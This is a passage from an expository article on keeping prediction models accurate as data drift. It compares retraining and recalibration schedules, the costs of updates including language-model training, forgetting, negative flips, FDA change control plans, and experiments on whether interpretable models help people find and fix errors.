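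Monthly retraining was nearly as good as weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing. In the median week, retraining every two months was as good as retraining every week. It did worse on average because of a minority of weeks when conditions changed quickly. The unretrained model's average error of 7.69 beds includes its good early years, and by 2024 its error had reached 10.6 beds.

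Williams and colleagues call the fortnightly and monthly schedules non-inferior to the weekly one because the differences were not statistically significant. That does not establish that the schedules are equally good. To show that, researchers normally decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and the article gives no such margin. But the gap between weekly and monthly retraining is only 0.16 beds a day, so it is hard to see how it could matter to a bed manager.

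In the same figures, each extra update helps much less as retraining becomes more frequent. Retraining once a year avoids about 1,300 bed-days of error a year compared with never retraining. Moving from yearly to monthly retraining avoids about 45 more bed-days per extra update, and moving from monthly to weekly avoids about 1.6. Weekly retraining is therefore worthwhile only if an update costs the hospital less than being wrong by 1.6 beds on one day.

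Computing time hardly affects the choice between weekly and monthly retraining. Each retraining takes five minutes, so a weekly schedule uses about four hours of machine time a year and a monthly one about one hour, counting four weeks to a month as the study does. If people have to check each new version before it goes live, that extra work is a better reason for a hospital to prefer the monthly schedule.

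One hospital's history includes only a small sample of possible shifts. Retraining every six months did slightly better than every three months, and every two years did slightly better than every year, which probably reflects lucky timing. The three-year schedule would have had its only update around the middle of 2022, a few months after the large wave of COVID-19 in Western Australia. At a hospital with a different history, retraining every two months might be enough, or monthly retraining might be too slow.

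Some of the error remains however often the model is retrained. In the third quarter of 2021, when the number of daily visits varied most, even the weekly version was wrong by an average of 5.0 beds a day. Williams and colleagues found that the weekly version's error correlated strongly (0.77) with the variability of visits. They suggest that hospitals could retrain when the bed error passes a preset limit, and possibly at least once a month, but they did not test such a rule.

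### When adjusting the intercept is enough

Because recalibration needs far fewer new outcomes than retraining, it can give a better model when new data are scarce. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, with a penalised logistic regression that uses 14 survey answers to estimate the probability that an American high-school student has reported a suicide attempt in the past year. It is a research model for survey data, and they warn against using it in schools or clinics without further validation.

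The score was fitted to the 2015 survey and applied unchanged to the next four. It ranked students about equally well throughout, with AUROCs of 0.852 to 0.860, and its calibration slope stayed within 0.01 of 1 after rounding. But its probabilities were too high on average in 2017, 2019 and 2023, an error that an intercept correction can fix.

The researchers then drew between 250 and 4,000 records from each later survey and used each sample for three kinds of update. A sample of 250 records typically contained only 19 to 27 students who had reported an attempt. Refitting the whole score on so few cases lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, while adjusting the intercept left the ranking almost intact. In all 50 repetitions for every survey, the intercept adjustment had the better AUROC and Brier score.

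The samples of 1,000 records contained around 100 reported attempts. The table shows how often each update gave close calibration, which the study defines as an intercept within 0.10 of zero and a slope between 0.90 and 1.10.

| Survey | Intercept before updating | Intercept adjusted | Intercept and slope adjusted | Score refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −0.266 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | −0.115 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
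| 2021 | 0.030 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | −0.148 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

In 2021 the score already met this definition, so it was best left unchanged. Even the intercept adjustment moved it outside the limits in 16% of repetitions, because chance variation in a sample can look like an error in the score. With 2,000 records, the intercept adjustment gave close calibration in 92% to 100% of repetitions across the four surveys.

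A more recent model was not reliably better either. One fitted to the whole 2021 survey had an intercept of −0.157 in 2023, about the same as the 2015 score's. But the refits in this experiment used only the new sample, without the 2015 data from more than 12,000 students. A refit that combined both might have done much better.

In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test ways of combining records from a target population with records from a related one, such as the same hospital in earlier years. Recalibrating only the intercept did poorly when the effects of the inputs differed between the two populations, which is a form of concept drift. Adjusting the slope as well often beat a model fitted to the target records alone, but its calibration was less stable. The most consistent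 method fitted the model to all the records and gave more weight to those that resembled the target population. A team that doesn't know what kind of shift it faces therefore has an intermediate option between recalibrating the intercept and fitting a new model to the target records alone.

### Updates triggered by an alarm

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested recalibration triggered by a drift alarm by replaying ten years of surgical data from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The drift detector ADWIN then monitored the calibration error. When it detected a change, a statistical procedure used the cases since that change to choose the smallest worthwhile update. The procedure could leave the model alone, adjust the intercept, adjust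 both the intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible correction, but it could not refit the forests.

Over the ten years, the procedure updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The updates kept all three well calibrated but restored accuracy only for the readmission model.

Accuracy here means the share of patients whom the model puts on the correct side of a fixed risk threshold, such as 8.8% for readmission. It is a poor measure of usefulness when the outcome is rare. A mortality model that predicted survival for everyone would be 99% accurate, while the real one started at 78% because it flags many patients who survive. Recalibration moves patients across the threshold, so it can change accuracy without improving how the model ranks patients by risk. This probably happened with readmissions. Their rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%,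 so the old model flagged too many patients, and lowering its probabilities removed false alarms. It also made the model miss more true readmissions, and its sensitivity, the share of readmitted patients it flagged, fell below the starting level.

An update that helps on average can help some patients more than others. Recalibrating the pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men, who made up about 91% of the cases, than for women. Recalibration raised accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them. The procedure had no option to refit the model, so the study can't show whether full retraining would have done better.

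In their study of loans, Rahman and Tabassum added retraining to the possible responses to distribution shift. Their rule is to do nothing after a small change in the inputs, recalibrate after a moderate one if calibration is poor, and retrain after a large one. They report that a version of this rule cost about 73% less than retraining every year, with only a modest loss in how well the model ranked borrowers.

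That saving assumes that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. The researchers also set the thresholds using results from the whole test period, which a bank would not have had at the time. They chose the rule for keeping performance steady from year to year rather than for reducing errors, and their measure of steadiness gives a perfect score to a model that is equally bad every year and penalises one that improves. A bank could check the rule by setting its thresholds on the first few years, applying it to the rest, and adding up the cost of errors and updates as in Regol and colleagues' formula.

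## What each update costs in computing, labels, checking and new errors

The cost ratio α depends on the full cost of one retraining. Regol and colleagues include computing and energy, experts' time to deploy and maintain the model, data collection and cleaning, and the extra risk of putting a new model into service, but they don't put a price on any of these. Independent estimates exist for computing, but organizations usually don't publish the other costs.

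### Computing

Each refit of the Perth admission model took Williams and colleagues five minutes on four H100 processors, or a third of an H100-hour. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, assumes a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. At $2, one refit costs about 67 cents and a year of weekly refits about $35, not counting the 64 ordinary processor cores also needed.

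Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, is at the other extreme. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, about 740 million times as much as one Perth refit. The estimated cost is $490 million, including 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost only $25 million to $62 million, and most of the money pays for the use of the hardware.

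Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices and from the depreciation of purchased hardware plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. But both calculations use the same estimate of H100-hours, so an error in that estimate would make both results wrong. The estimate rests on vague public statements by xAI and an assumption about how far the company scaled up from Grok 3.

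Language models are expensive to train because the computing required grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A common approximation is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of text, so doubling both quadruples the computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that computing for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that training cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of 45 models estimated that cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year.

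These estimates do not include a closed frontier model from 2026. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations has 33 entries, none released that year. Epoch AI names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. Multiplying $490 million by 3.5 gives roughly $1.7 billion for a leading model one year after Grok 4, but this is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any actual model. Individual models can depart from the trend. For example, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's.

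Even the older estimates for closed models are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the amount of computing from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose computing it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Some entries, such as Claude Opus 4, are labeled "speculative", which in Epoch AI's main database means the figure could be 30 times too high or too low.

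The price of a final training run also leaves out most of what developers spend on computing to develop a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on the final runs of released models with all spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% of $216 million at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models.

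The cost of an update depends on what the developer changes. Retraining with the same methods on newer text would cost about as much as the final training run. A new generation of models usually involves new methods as well as newer text, so the developer has to repeat much of the experimentation. The available figures for 2026 are company totals that cannot be divided among models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. For 2025, Epoch AI cites press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training.

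Long training runs also make models less current at release, because the world keeps changing during the run. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, and Epoch AI considers runs longer than nine months uneconomical. If a developer fixes the training text before a nine-month run begins, the newest facts in it are at least nine months old when the model comes out.

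### Continued pretraining

A developer can avoid most of this expense by training the existing model further on new text. The largest public test of this approach is by Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, who updated a language model with 3 billion parameters month by month. They used 114 releases of the web archive Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024, and revealed them to the model one at a time. The procedure has four steps:

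1. **Start from the current weights.** The model first learned from 110 billion tokens of the May 2013 release. Each of the 113 later updates used about 2.9 billion more.
2. **Add new text.** In one version, half of each update's tokens came from the latest month.
3. **Replay old text.** The other half came in equal parts from all the earlier months. By the 101st month, that meant about 1.5 billion new tokens and 15 million from each of the 100 months before.
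4. **Set the learning rate**, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. It rises at the start of an update and then falls. The best peak was a thirtieth of the one in the original training. Li and colleagues also tried lowering the peak from one update to the next.

For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, each on equal amounts of text from all the months available at the time. The table shows how much higher each method's perplexity was than that of the newest of these models on the same test text. Lower is better, and a negative value means the method did better than the newest model.

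| Method | Tokens in total | Text older than the latest update | Text from the same month | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 8.5% | −1.1% | 15.6% |
| Half new, half replay | 440 billion | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Half new, half replay, falling peaks | 440 billion | −0.2% | 1.6% | 16.6% |
| Equal shares for every month | 440 billion | 0.1% | 4.5% | 17.8% |
| Seven models from scratch | 1.16 trillion | −0.3% | 3.8% | 17.7% |

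Half replay with falling peaks matched the seven models trained from scratch when tested on older text and beat them on current text, using 2.6 times less computing. The advantage on current text is expected, since each model trained from scratch was up to two years old before a new one replaced it.

Continued pretraining saves the most computing when updates are frequent, so the factor of 2.6 applies only to this retraining schedule. The newest from-scratch model used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continued run, so a developer who needed only one model, in July 2024, would have used less computing by training from scratch. A developer who wanted a new model every month, trained from scratch on the same schedule of token budgets, would have needed about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the continued run.

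The continued model also had twice as much training text as the newest from-scratch model. When Li and colleagues limited it to the same 220 billion tokens, its perplexity was 2.5% higher than the newest model's on older text and 5.7% higher on current text. Both results are worse than those of the seven from-scratch models, though the continued run then needed only a fifth of their computing.

The savings might not be the same for the largest models. The whole continued run took about 8 × 10²¹ operations by the six-operations approximation, and Grok 4's training took about 60,000 times as many. Most of the tests measured perplexity because the researchers found accuracy measures too noisy for models this small.

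### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

The 8.5% in the first row of the table results from forgetting. Training on new text changes the same weights that hold older knowledge, and nothing in the new text corrects the damage. Li and colleagues found that replay was the most effective remedy. Elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to the weights that matter most for older text, reduced the 8.5% only to 5.7%. Penalising the model for departing from its previous outputs had almost no effect. Both alternatives to replay need additional memory during training.

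Replay requires developers to keep the old text, but they may have to delete some of it, for example when their right to use it expires. Li and colleagues did not count storage costs, which they expect to be small compared with training costs.

Some forgetting is useful. In the mayor example, replaying old news articles would repeat the sentences that name Larsen, the former mayor. The effect of replay varies by subject. On questions about mathematics, where old answers remain correct, a training mixture with half replayed text lowered perplexity on older material by about 5%. On the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library that dates from 2016, the same mixture raised perplexity because much of the replayed text predated the library. Replay made hardly any difference on Wikipedia passages whose facts had changed. None of the methods beat training from scratch on every test, and models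 trained from scratch were clearly better on the documentation of NumPy, an older library.

Forgetting was slightly worse in a model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 3 billion, so it does not grow with model size as computing does. The choice of method affected forgetting much more than model size did.

Repeated updates can also make a network worse at learning new tasks. This problem is called loss of plasticity, and it is distinct from forgetting, in which a network loses what it already knew. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of small tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks learned the early tasks well, but after thousands of tasks, those trained in the standard way did about as badly on new ones as a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

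As training continued, many units in these networks stopped responding to any input, the weights grew large, and the remaining units became less varied. A newly initialised network has none of these faults, which is one argument for occasionally starting from scratch. Dohare and colleagues propose a more gradual remedy, continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a very small share of the units that contribute least to the network's output.

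Li and colleagues did not test separately for loss of plasticity. Over 113 updates, the model they trained only on new text averaged slightly lower perplexity on current text than the newest model trained from scratch. A severe loss of plasticity is therefore unlikely in this setting, although the average could hide a decline in the last few years. The Perth model avoids both problems because each refit starts from scratch on a window of recent visits.

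### Cases that the new model gets wrong

An update can raise accuracy and still introduce errors. Suppose that a model is right in 90% of 10,000 cases, and its successor is right in 92% of them:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 8,700 | 300 |
| **Old model wrong** | 500 | 500 |

The 300 cases in the top right are negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The two accuracy figures do not determine this number. It would be zero if the new model corrected 200 errors and changed nothing else, 720 if the two models made their errors independently, and at most 800, if all of the new model's errors were new.

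A new error may do more harm than an old one, because the people who use the model have already learned to work around its familiar mistakes. A cost formula based only on the error rate leaves out this difference. It counts this update as 200 fewer errors, which is correct if all errors are equally harmful. In this example, the update does more harm than good if each new error does more than about 1.67 times the harm that each corrected error did, which is the 500 corrected errors divided by the 300 new ones.

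Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update which makes a model more accurate can make the model and its user less accurate together. Someone who works with a model every day forms an idea of where it fails and overrules it there. A nurse, for example, might have found that a triage model is reliable for children with asthma and unreliable for infants. If an update corrects the errors for infants but adds errors for children with asthma, the nurse will reject good advice about the infants and accept bad advice about the children with asthma.

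Their measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the table it is 8,700 out of 9,000, or 96.7%. On data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, they found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, so they added a term to the training objective that penalises the new model more heavily for errors on cases the old one got right. A developer can increase this penalty to reduce negative flips, but this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

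Flexible models are probably more prone to negative flips than simple ones, though this is inferred from how the models work, not from measured flip rates at equal accuracy. Refitting a logistic regression with five inputs on slightly newer data usually changes its weights only a little, so predictions change mainly for cases near the threshold. A large neural network retrained on the same data with a different random seed can make different errors, as the repeated training of image networks showed.

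### Labels and the wait for outcomes

For some models, labels cost almost nothing. A hospital records every admission anyway, and a language model needs no separate labels in pretraining because the text already contains each next token. Each monthly release of Common Crawl supplied 100 to 500 billion tokens after filtering, far more than the 2.9 billion Li and colleagues used per update.

Some models need people to label their new training data, and the price depends on who is qualified to do it. If a hospital wants 2,000 new chest X-rays labelled, and two radiologists each spend three minutes on every image, the work takes 200 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the labels cost $40,000, while the processor time for refitting a small model on them might cost less than a dollar. For a model of this kind, halving the number of labels saves far more money than any reduction in computing.

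A flexible model trained from scratch generally needs more labels than a simple one, because it has more to estimate. Pretraining weakens this connection. The frozen encoders in the portrait experiments, for example, were large networks but left only about 770 to 2,000 parameters to fit. Recalibration needs even fewer labels, however flexible the model is.

Some labels take a fixed time to arrive, and spending more money doesn't shorten the wait. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days, the most recent patients with complete outcomes left hospital 30 days ago, so every retrained model is at least 30 days behind. The delay is much longer for two-year loans. A team can train on earlier signs instead, such as missed payments in the first months, but the model then learns to predict those signs, and their relation to the final outcome may also change.

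### Checking and release

Before replacing a model, a team has to show that the new one is better, using labelled cases that neither model was trained on. For the same gain in accuracy, an update that changes more predictions needs more of these cases. In the example with 300 negative flips in 10,000, about 1,600 cases would give an 80% chance of confirming the two-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the two models made their errors independently, there would be 720 negative flips, and the same test would need about 3,200 cases.

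Testing each group of patients or customers separately multiplies the number of cases needed. The amount of testing depends on the size of the expected improvement and the number of groups, not directly on the model's capacity. If the model is interpretable, a reviewer can shorten the testing by reading which weights or curves have changed. Reviewers can't interpret a list of changed weights from a large neural network, so they have to rely on testing alone.

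In a staged release, the team first runs the new model alongside the old one without using its predictions, then lets it handle a small share of cases, and replaces the old model only if nothing goes wrong. A small share is enough to reveal only large faults, such as a crash or a sudden run of absurd predictions, which would be obvious almost immediately. If the new model handles 1% of 10,000 monthly cases, it would be expected to make about 8 errors where the old model would have made 10, and chance alone can easily produce a bigger difference.

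Checking also takes time, during which the new model ages. In the earlier worked example, retraining cost $2,000 and the error rate rose by one percentage point a month. If approval takes a month, every new model enters service one month old and makes 100 more errors a month than it would have without the delay. At $5 each, those errors cost $1,500 over a three-month interval, three quarters of the cost of retraining. Williams and colleagues give the computing time for each refit at Perth but not the staff time that checking it would require.

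### Approval of changes to medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally must review any change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Monthly updates to a diagnostic model would be impractical if every retraining needed this review. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

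The FDA's final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI, published in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- **A description of the modifications**, such as retraining on new patients to maintain accuracy, or extending the model to images from another make of scanner. It should say whether updates will be automatic or manual, and the same at every hospital or different.
- **A modification protocol**, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the performance that a new version must reach.
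- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan moves much of the work of approval from each update to the original application. It suits a model that needs regular refitting on the same inputs for the same purpose. The manufacturer still has to test each version against the limits in the protocol, and cannot use the plan to release a version that fails.

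Unforeseen changes remain expensive. If medical practice shifts so much that the model needs a new kind of input, or doctors want to use it for a different purpose, the existing plan probably won't cover the change and the manufacturer may have to apply again. The guidance gives no price for writing or following a plan. Its requirements apply to both a short scoring rule in a device's software and a large neural network if both use machine learning, although the scoring rule can change in far fewer ways.

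## Experiments on whether people can correct interpretable models faster

To correct a faulty model, people must notice that its predictions are wrong, find the cause, and fix the model. A readable model might speed up any of these steps, but making one step easier does not guarantee a faster correction overall. For example, Google's engineers could read the formula behind Flu Trends, but they left it in service through more than a year of overestimates.

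Experiments with people have mostly tested whether they notice a model's mistakes. The evidence on diagnosing and fixing those mistakes comes largely from researchers demonstrating models and tools they built themselves.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is the best-known argument for using interpretable models wherever mistakes are serious. She defines an interpretable model as a model that developers restrict in form so that people can use it or so that it respects known facts, for instance that a risk never falls as some input rises. She contrasts this with the common practice of building a second model to explain a black box, which may be too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by its owner.

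Rudin's main objection is that the second model, built to explain the black box, cannot be right everywhere. If it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. A team looking for a fault then has two models to troubleshoot. Even an accurate explanation can leave out what the team needs to know. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a prediction, but Rudin shows that the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one photograph of a dog.

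Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least on data in rows and columns with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made significant improvements by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, because they found errors in the records and false assumptions about how the records had arisen. This is direct experience of finding causes of poor performance, but it comes from one project, which did not compare teams using readable models with teams using opaque ones.

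Another of Rudin's arguments depends more on the number of inputs than on readability. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. A three-rule model using only age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, and only 3% of its forms would contain an error. But Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published the formula, and the form would still be just as long.

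She concedes that interpretable models can take more work to build. The restrictions make the models harder to fit, experts have to decide what a readable model looks like in their field, and many organisations have no analysts with the training. Some of that work may have to be repeated at every retraining. On the Broward County data, however, a computer found the best set of rules in under a minute.

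### The asthma rule in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced written rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

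A hospital that used this rule to decide on admissions might have sent home the people who most needed treatment. Their risk was low because they received intensive care, so by acting on the predictions the hospital would have changed the relation between asthma and death, causing concept drift. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger because, as Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a model scores better on the test set if it learns the pattern. He adds that the same model would be good for a health insurer and needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

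The project's neural networks were more accurate than its readable models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and knew several ways to remove the pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients or deleting the asthma input. It still rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they contained.

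Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, fitted to records from the same project. Its formula is:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₆(last input) + ten terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is the curve for one input, and the constant b sets the average risk. The model had an AUROC of 0.857 on the test patients, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). Its asthma graph immediately showed the same pattern as before.

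A person can repair the model by setting the asthma graph to zero or redrawing it. As an invented example, suppose one patient in ten has asthma, and the fitted graph adds −0.36 to the log-odds of patients with asthma and 0.04 to those of everyone else, so that it averages zero. The table shows how each repair changes the prediction for two patients whose predicted risk was 10%.

| Asthma graph | Patient with asthma | Patient without asthma |
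|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 10% | 10% |
| Set to zero | 13.7% | 9.6% |
| Redrawn as a mirror image | 18.6% | 9.3% |

The change takes seconds and leaves the other 55 graphs as they were. Choosing the right height is harder, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Setting the graph to zero treats asthma as having no effect on risk, but Caruana and colleagues believe asthma patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital.

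In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk too, perhaps because these patients also get earlier and more intensive care. A conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease and states that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned these patterns as well. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them. This supports Rudin's objection to examining one model to understand another.

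The graph for heart rate revealed a fault in the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal, and the data contained a zero instead of the actual rate for 91% of patients.

Inspection becomes much harder as models grow. The same researchers built an additive model of hospital readmission with 4,456 terms. Reading every term's graph at one minute each would take about 74 hours. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, or by their effect on one patient's prediction, but a dangerous pattern that affects few patients could still rank low.

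Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and refitting the model would change the graphs of related inputs. If a team deleted asthma from the data and refitted, the graph for wheezing or chronic lung disease might show part of the asthma effect. Ordinary retraining on new records from the same hospitals would probably also bring the asthma effect back, so a team that retrains every month has to repeat the edit or build it into the fitting procedure.

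Most faults caused by distribution shift are harder to see than the asthma rule, which looked wrong to any doctor. A curve that was right in 2019 still looks plausible in 2024. Someone reading EuroSCORE's list of points could have confirmed that older patients were at higher risk without knowing that the predicted death rates had become far too high. Readers can spot an outdated curve if they know what has changed, such as a new treatment. Otherwise they need recent outcomes. With enough of those, they could fit a second additive model and compare the two sets of curves.

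### Editing curves with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit such curves without writing code. The user can select part of a curve and replace it with a straight line, make it rise or fall steadily, level it with a neighbouring value, or delete its effect. The program immediately recalculates accuracy for all cases, for the affected cases, or for a group such as women. It also shows which other characteristics the affected cases share and keeps every earlier version so the user can undo an edit.

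A doctor on the team used it to edit a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, fitted to a hospital's records of 26,564 young patients. The model predicted a higher risk at a body temperature of 96°F than at 95°F. The doctor knew of no physiological reason for this peak and smoothed it out. The predicted risk also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine brought the fever down and so began sepsis treatment too late for it to be counted in the model. The doctor flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

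These edits rest on medical judgement, including about which errors do more harm, and nobody tested the proposed causes. The doctor left in place an odd jump in predicted risk at very high blood pressure, where the readings were probably errors, because a false alarm for sepsis does less harm than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they might instead lower the predicted risks in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are the greater danger.

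For the evaluation, the researchers recruited seven data scientists through the online forum of a software library for additive models. All seven had built such models at work. Each had an eight-minute tutorial and then worked with a model of loan repayment, in a session of about an hour. On a seven-point scale, they rated the program an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment.

The ratings don't show whether GAM Changer helps people correct a model faster. Participants worked from a list of suggested edits, so they did not have to find the faults themselves. The study had no comparison group using an opaque model or ordinary programming tools, and the researchers did not measure how long each repair took or test whether it improved later predictions. The seven participants were also volunteers from a forum for additive models, so they were likely to be unusually favourable towards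 such models.

The session showed that people can read the same curve and disagree about whether it is wrong. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more, and the task list suggested raising their scores. Five of the seven participants said the original pattern made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway. One did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt, and the other argued that different inputs would account for inexperience. Another participant left the pattern unchanged, and one wanted to ask finance experts first.

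### Side effects of a hand edit

A hand edit changes the prediction for everyone on that part of the curve, including people for whom the old prediction was right. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, and the researchers raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. The edited model wrongly classified two more survivors as deaths, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but those two were 7% of the patients affected. The 28 patients were also disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

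The choice of editing tool can matter as much as the decision to edit. In the sepsis model, the predicted risk fluctuated as children's breathing rates rose above normal for their age. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau in the range typical of asthma and bronchiolitis, where children breathe fast but rarely need treatment for sepsis. The doctor therefore chose a tool that only stops the curve from falling.

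GAM Changer's accuracy figures are a weak test of such edits. In both medical examples, the program calculated them on patients from the training data, which contain the treatment patterns the doctors wanted to remove. Correcting the asthma graph can therefore lower measured accuracy even if it makes the model safer. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as a secondary measure and write that their safeguards cannot guarantee that users won't introduce bias or overfit the model.

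A hand edit needs a test on recent cases that nobody used for training or editing. The team can list every patient whose prediction the edit moves across the threshold for action, and ask doctors who did not make the edit to check for negative flips. Outcomes alone may not show whether the asthma edit is right, because patients with asthma who still receive intensive care will continue to do well.

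### When a clear model hides a mistake

The largest set of experiments on readability tested whether ordinary people notice a bad prediction. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. In the first experiment, some people had help from a linear model with two inputs and others from one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only a black box. A further group had no model. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

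Each participant first estimated the prices of ten typical apartments. The last apartment in the test was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction. Unlike people with the black box, those with the clear model could see that figure on the screen.

On typical apartments, people who saw the clear two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, and most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003).

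The later experiments varied the conditions to find out why. The table shows how the clear model affected people's ability to correct the price of the same apartment.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Worse correction |
| Second | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse correction |
| Third | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
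| Fourth, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction first | Worse correction |
| Fourth, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is information overload, in which people are too busy with the weights to notice that the apartment is strange. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or thought of. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People with the clear model guessed accurately, which gave them a high number to anchor on. People with the black box guessed too low, apparently because they expected the model to allow for the odd layout. Anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain the results, since the clear model still did harm in the fourth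 experiment, where nobody made such a guess. The effect of the warning fits the overload explanation better.

These results apply only partly to experts repairing a failed system. The participants were laypeople who had no reason to suspect a fault, and they could change only their own estimate. A repair team already knows that something is wrong and can spend days on it. The group that received a warning was closer to that situation, and in that group the clear model's disadvantage disappeared, but the model still had no significant advantage. A busy doctor who sees a score with a column of weights beside it is in much the same position as the participants without a warning.

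The researchers themselves are a small example of experts using a readable model well. They saw from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the misleading apartments, which they remark would have been harder with a black box. Their task differed from that of the participants, who were trying to price an apartment rather than search for the model's weaknesses.

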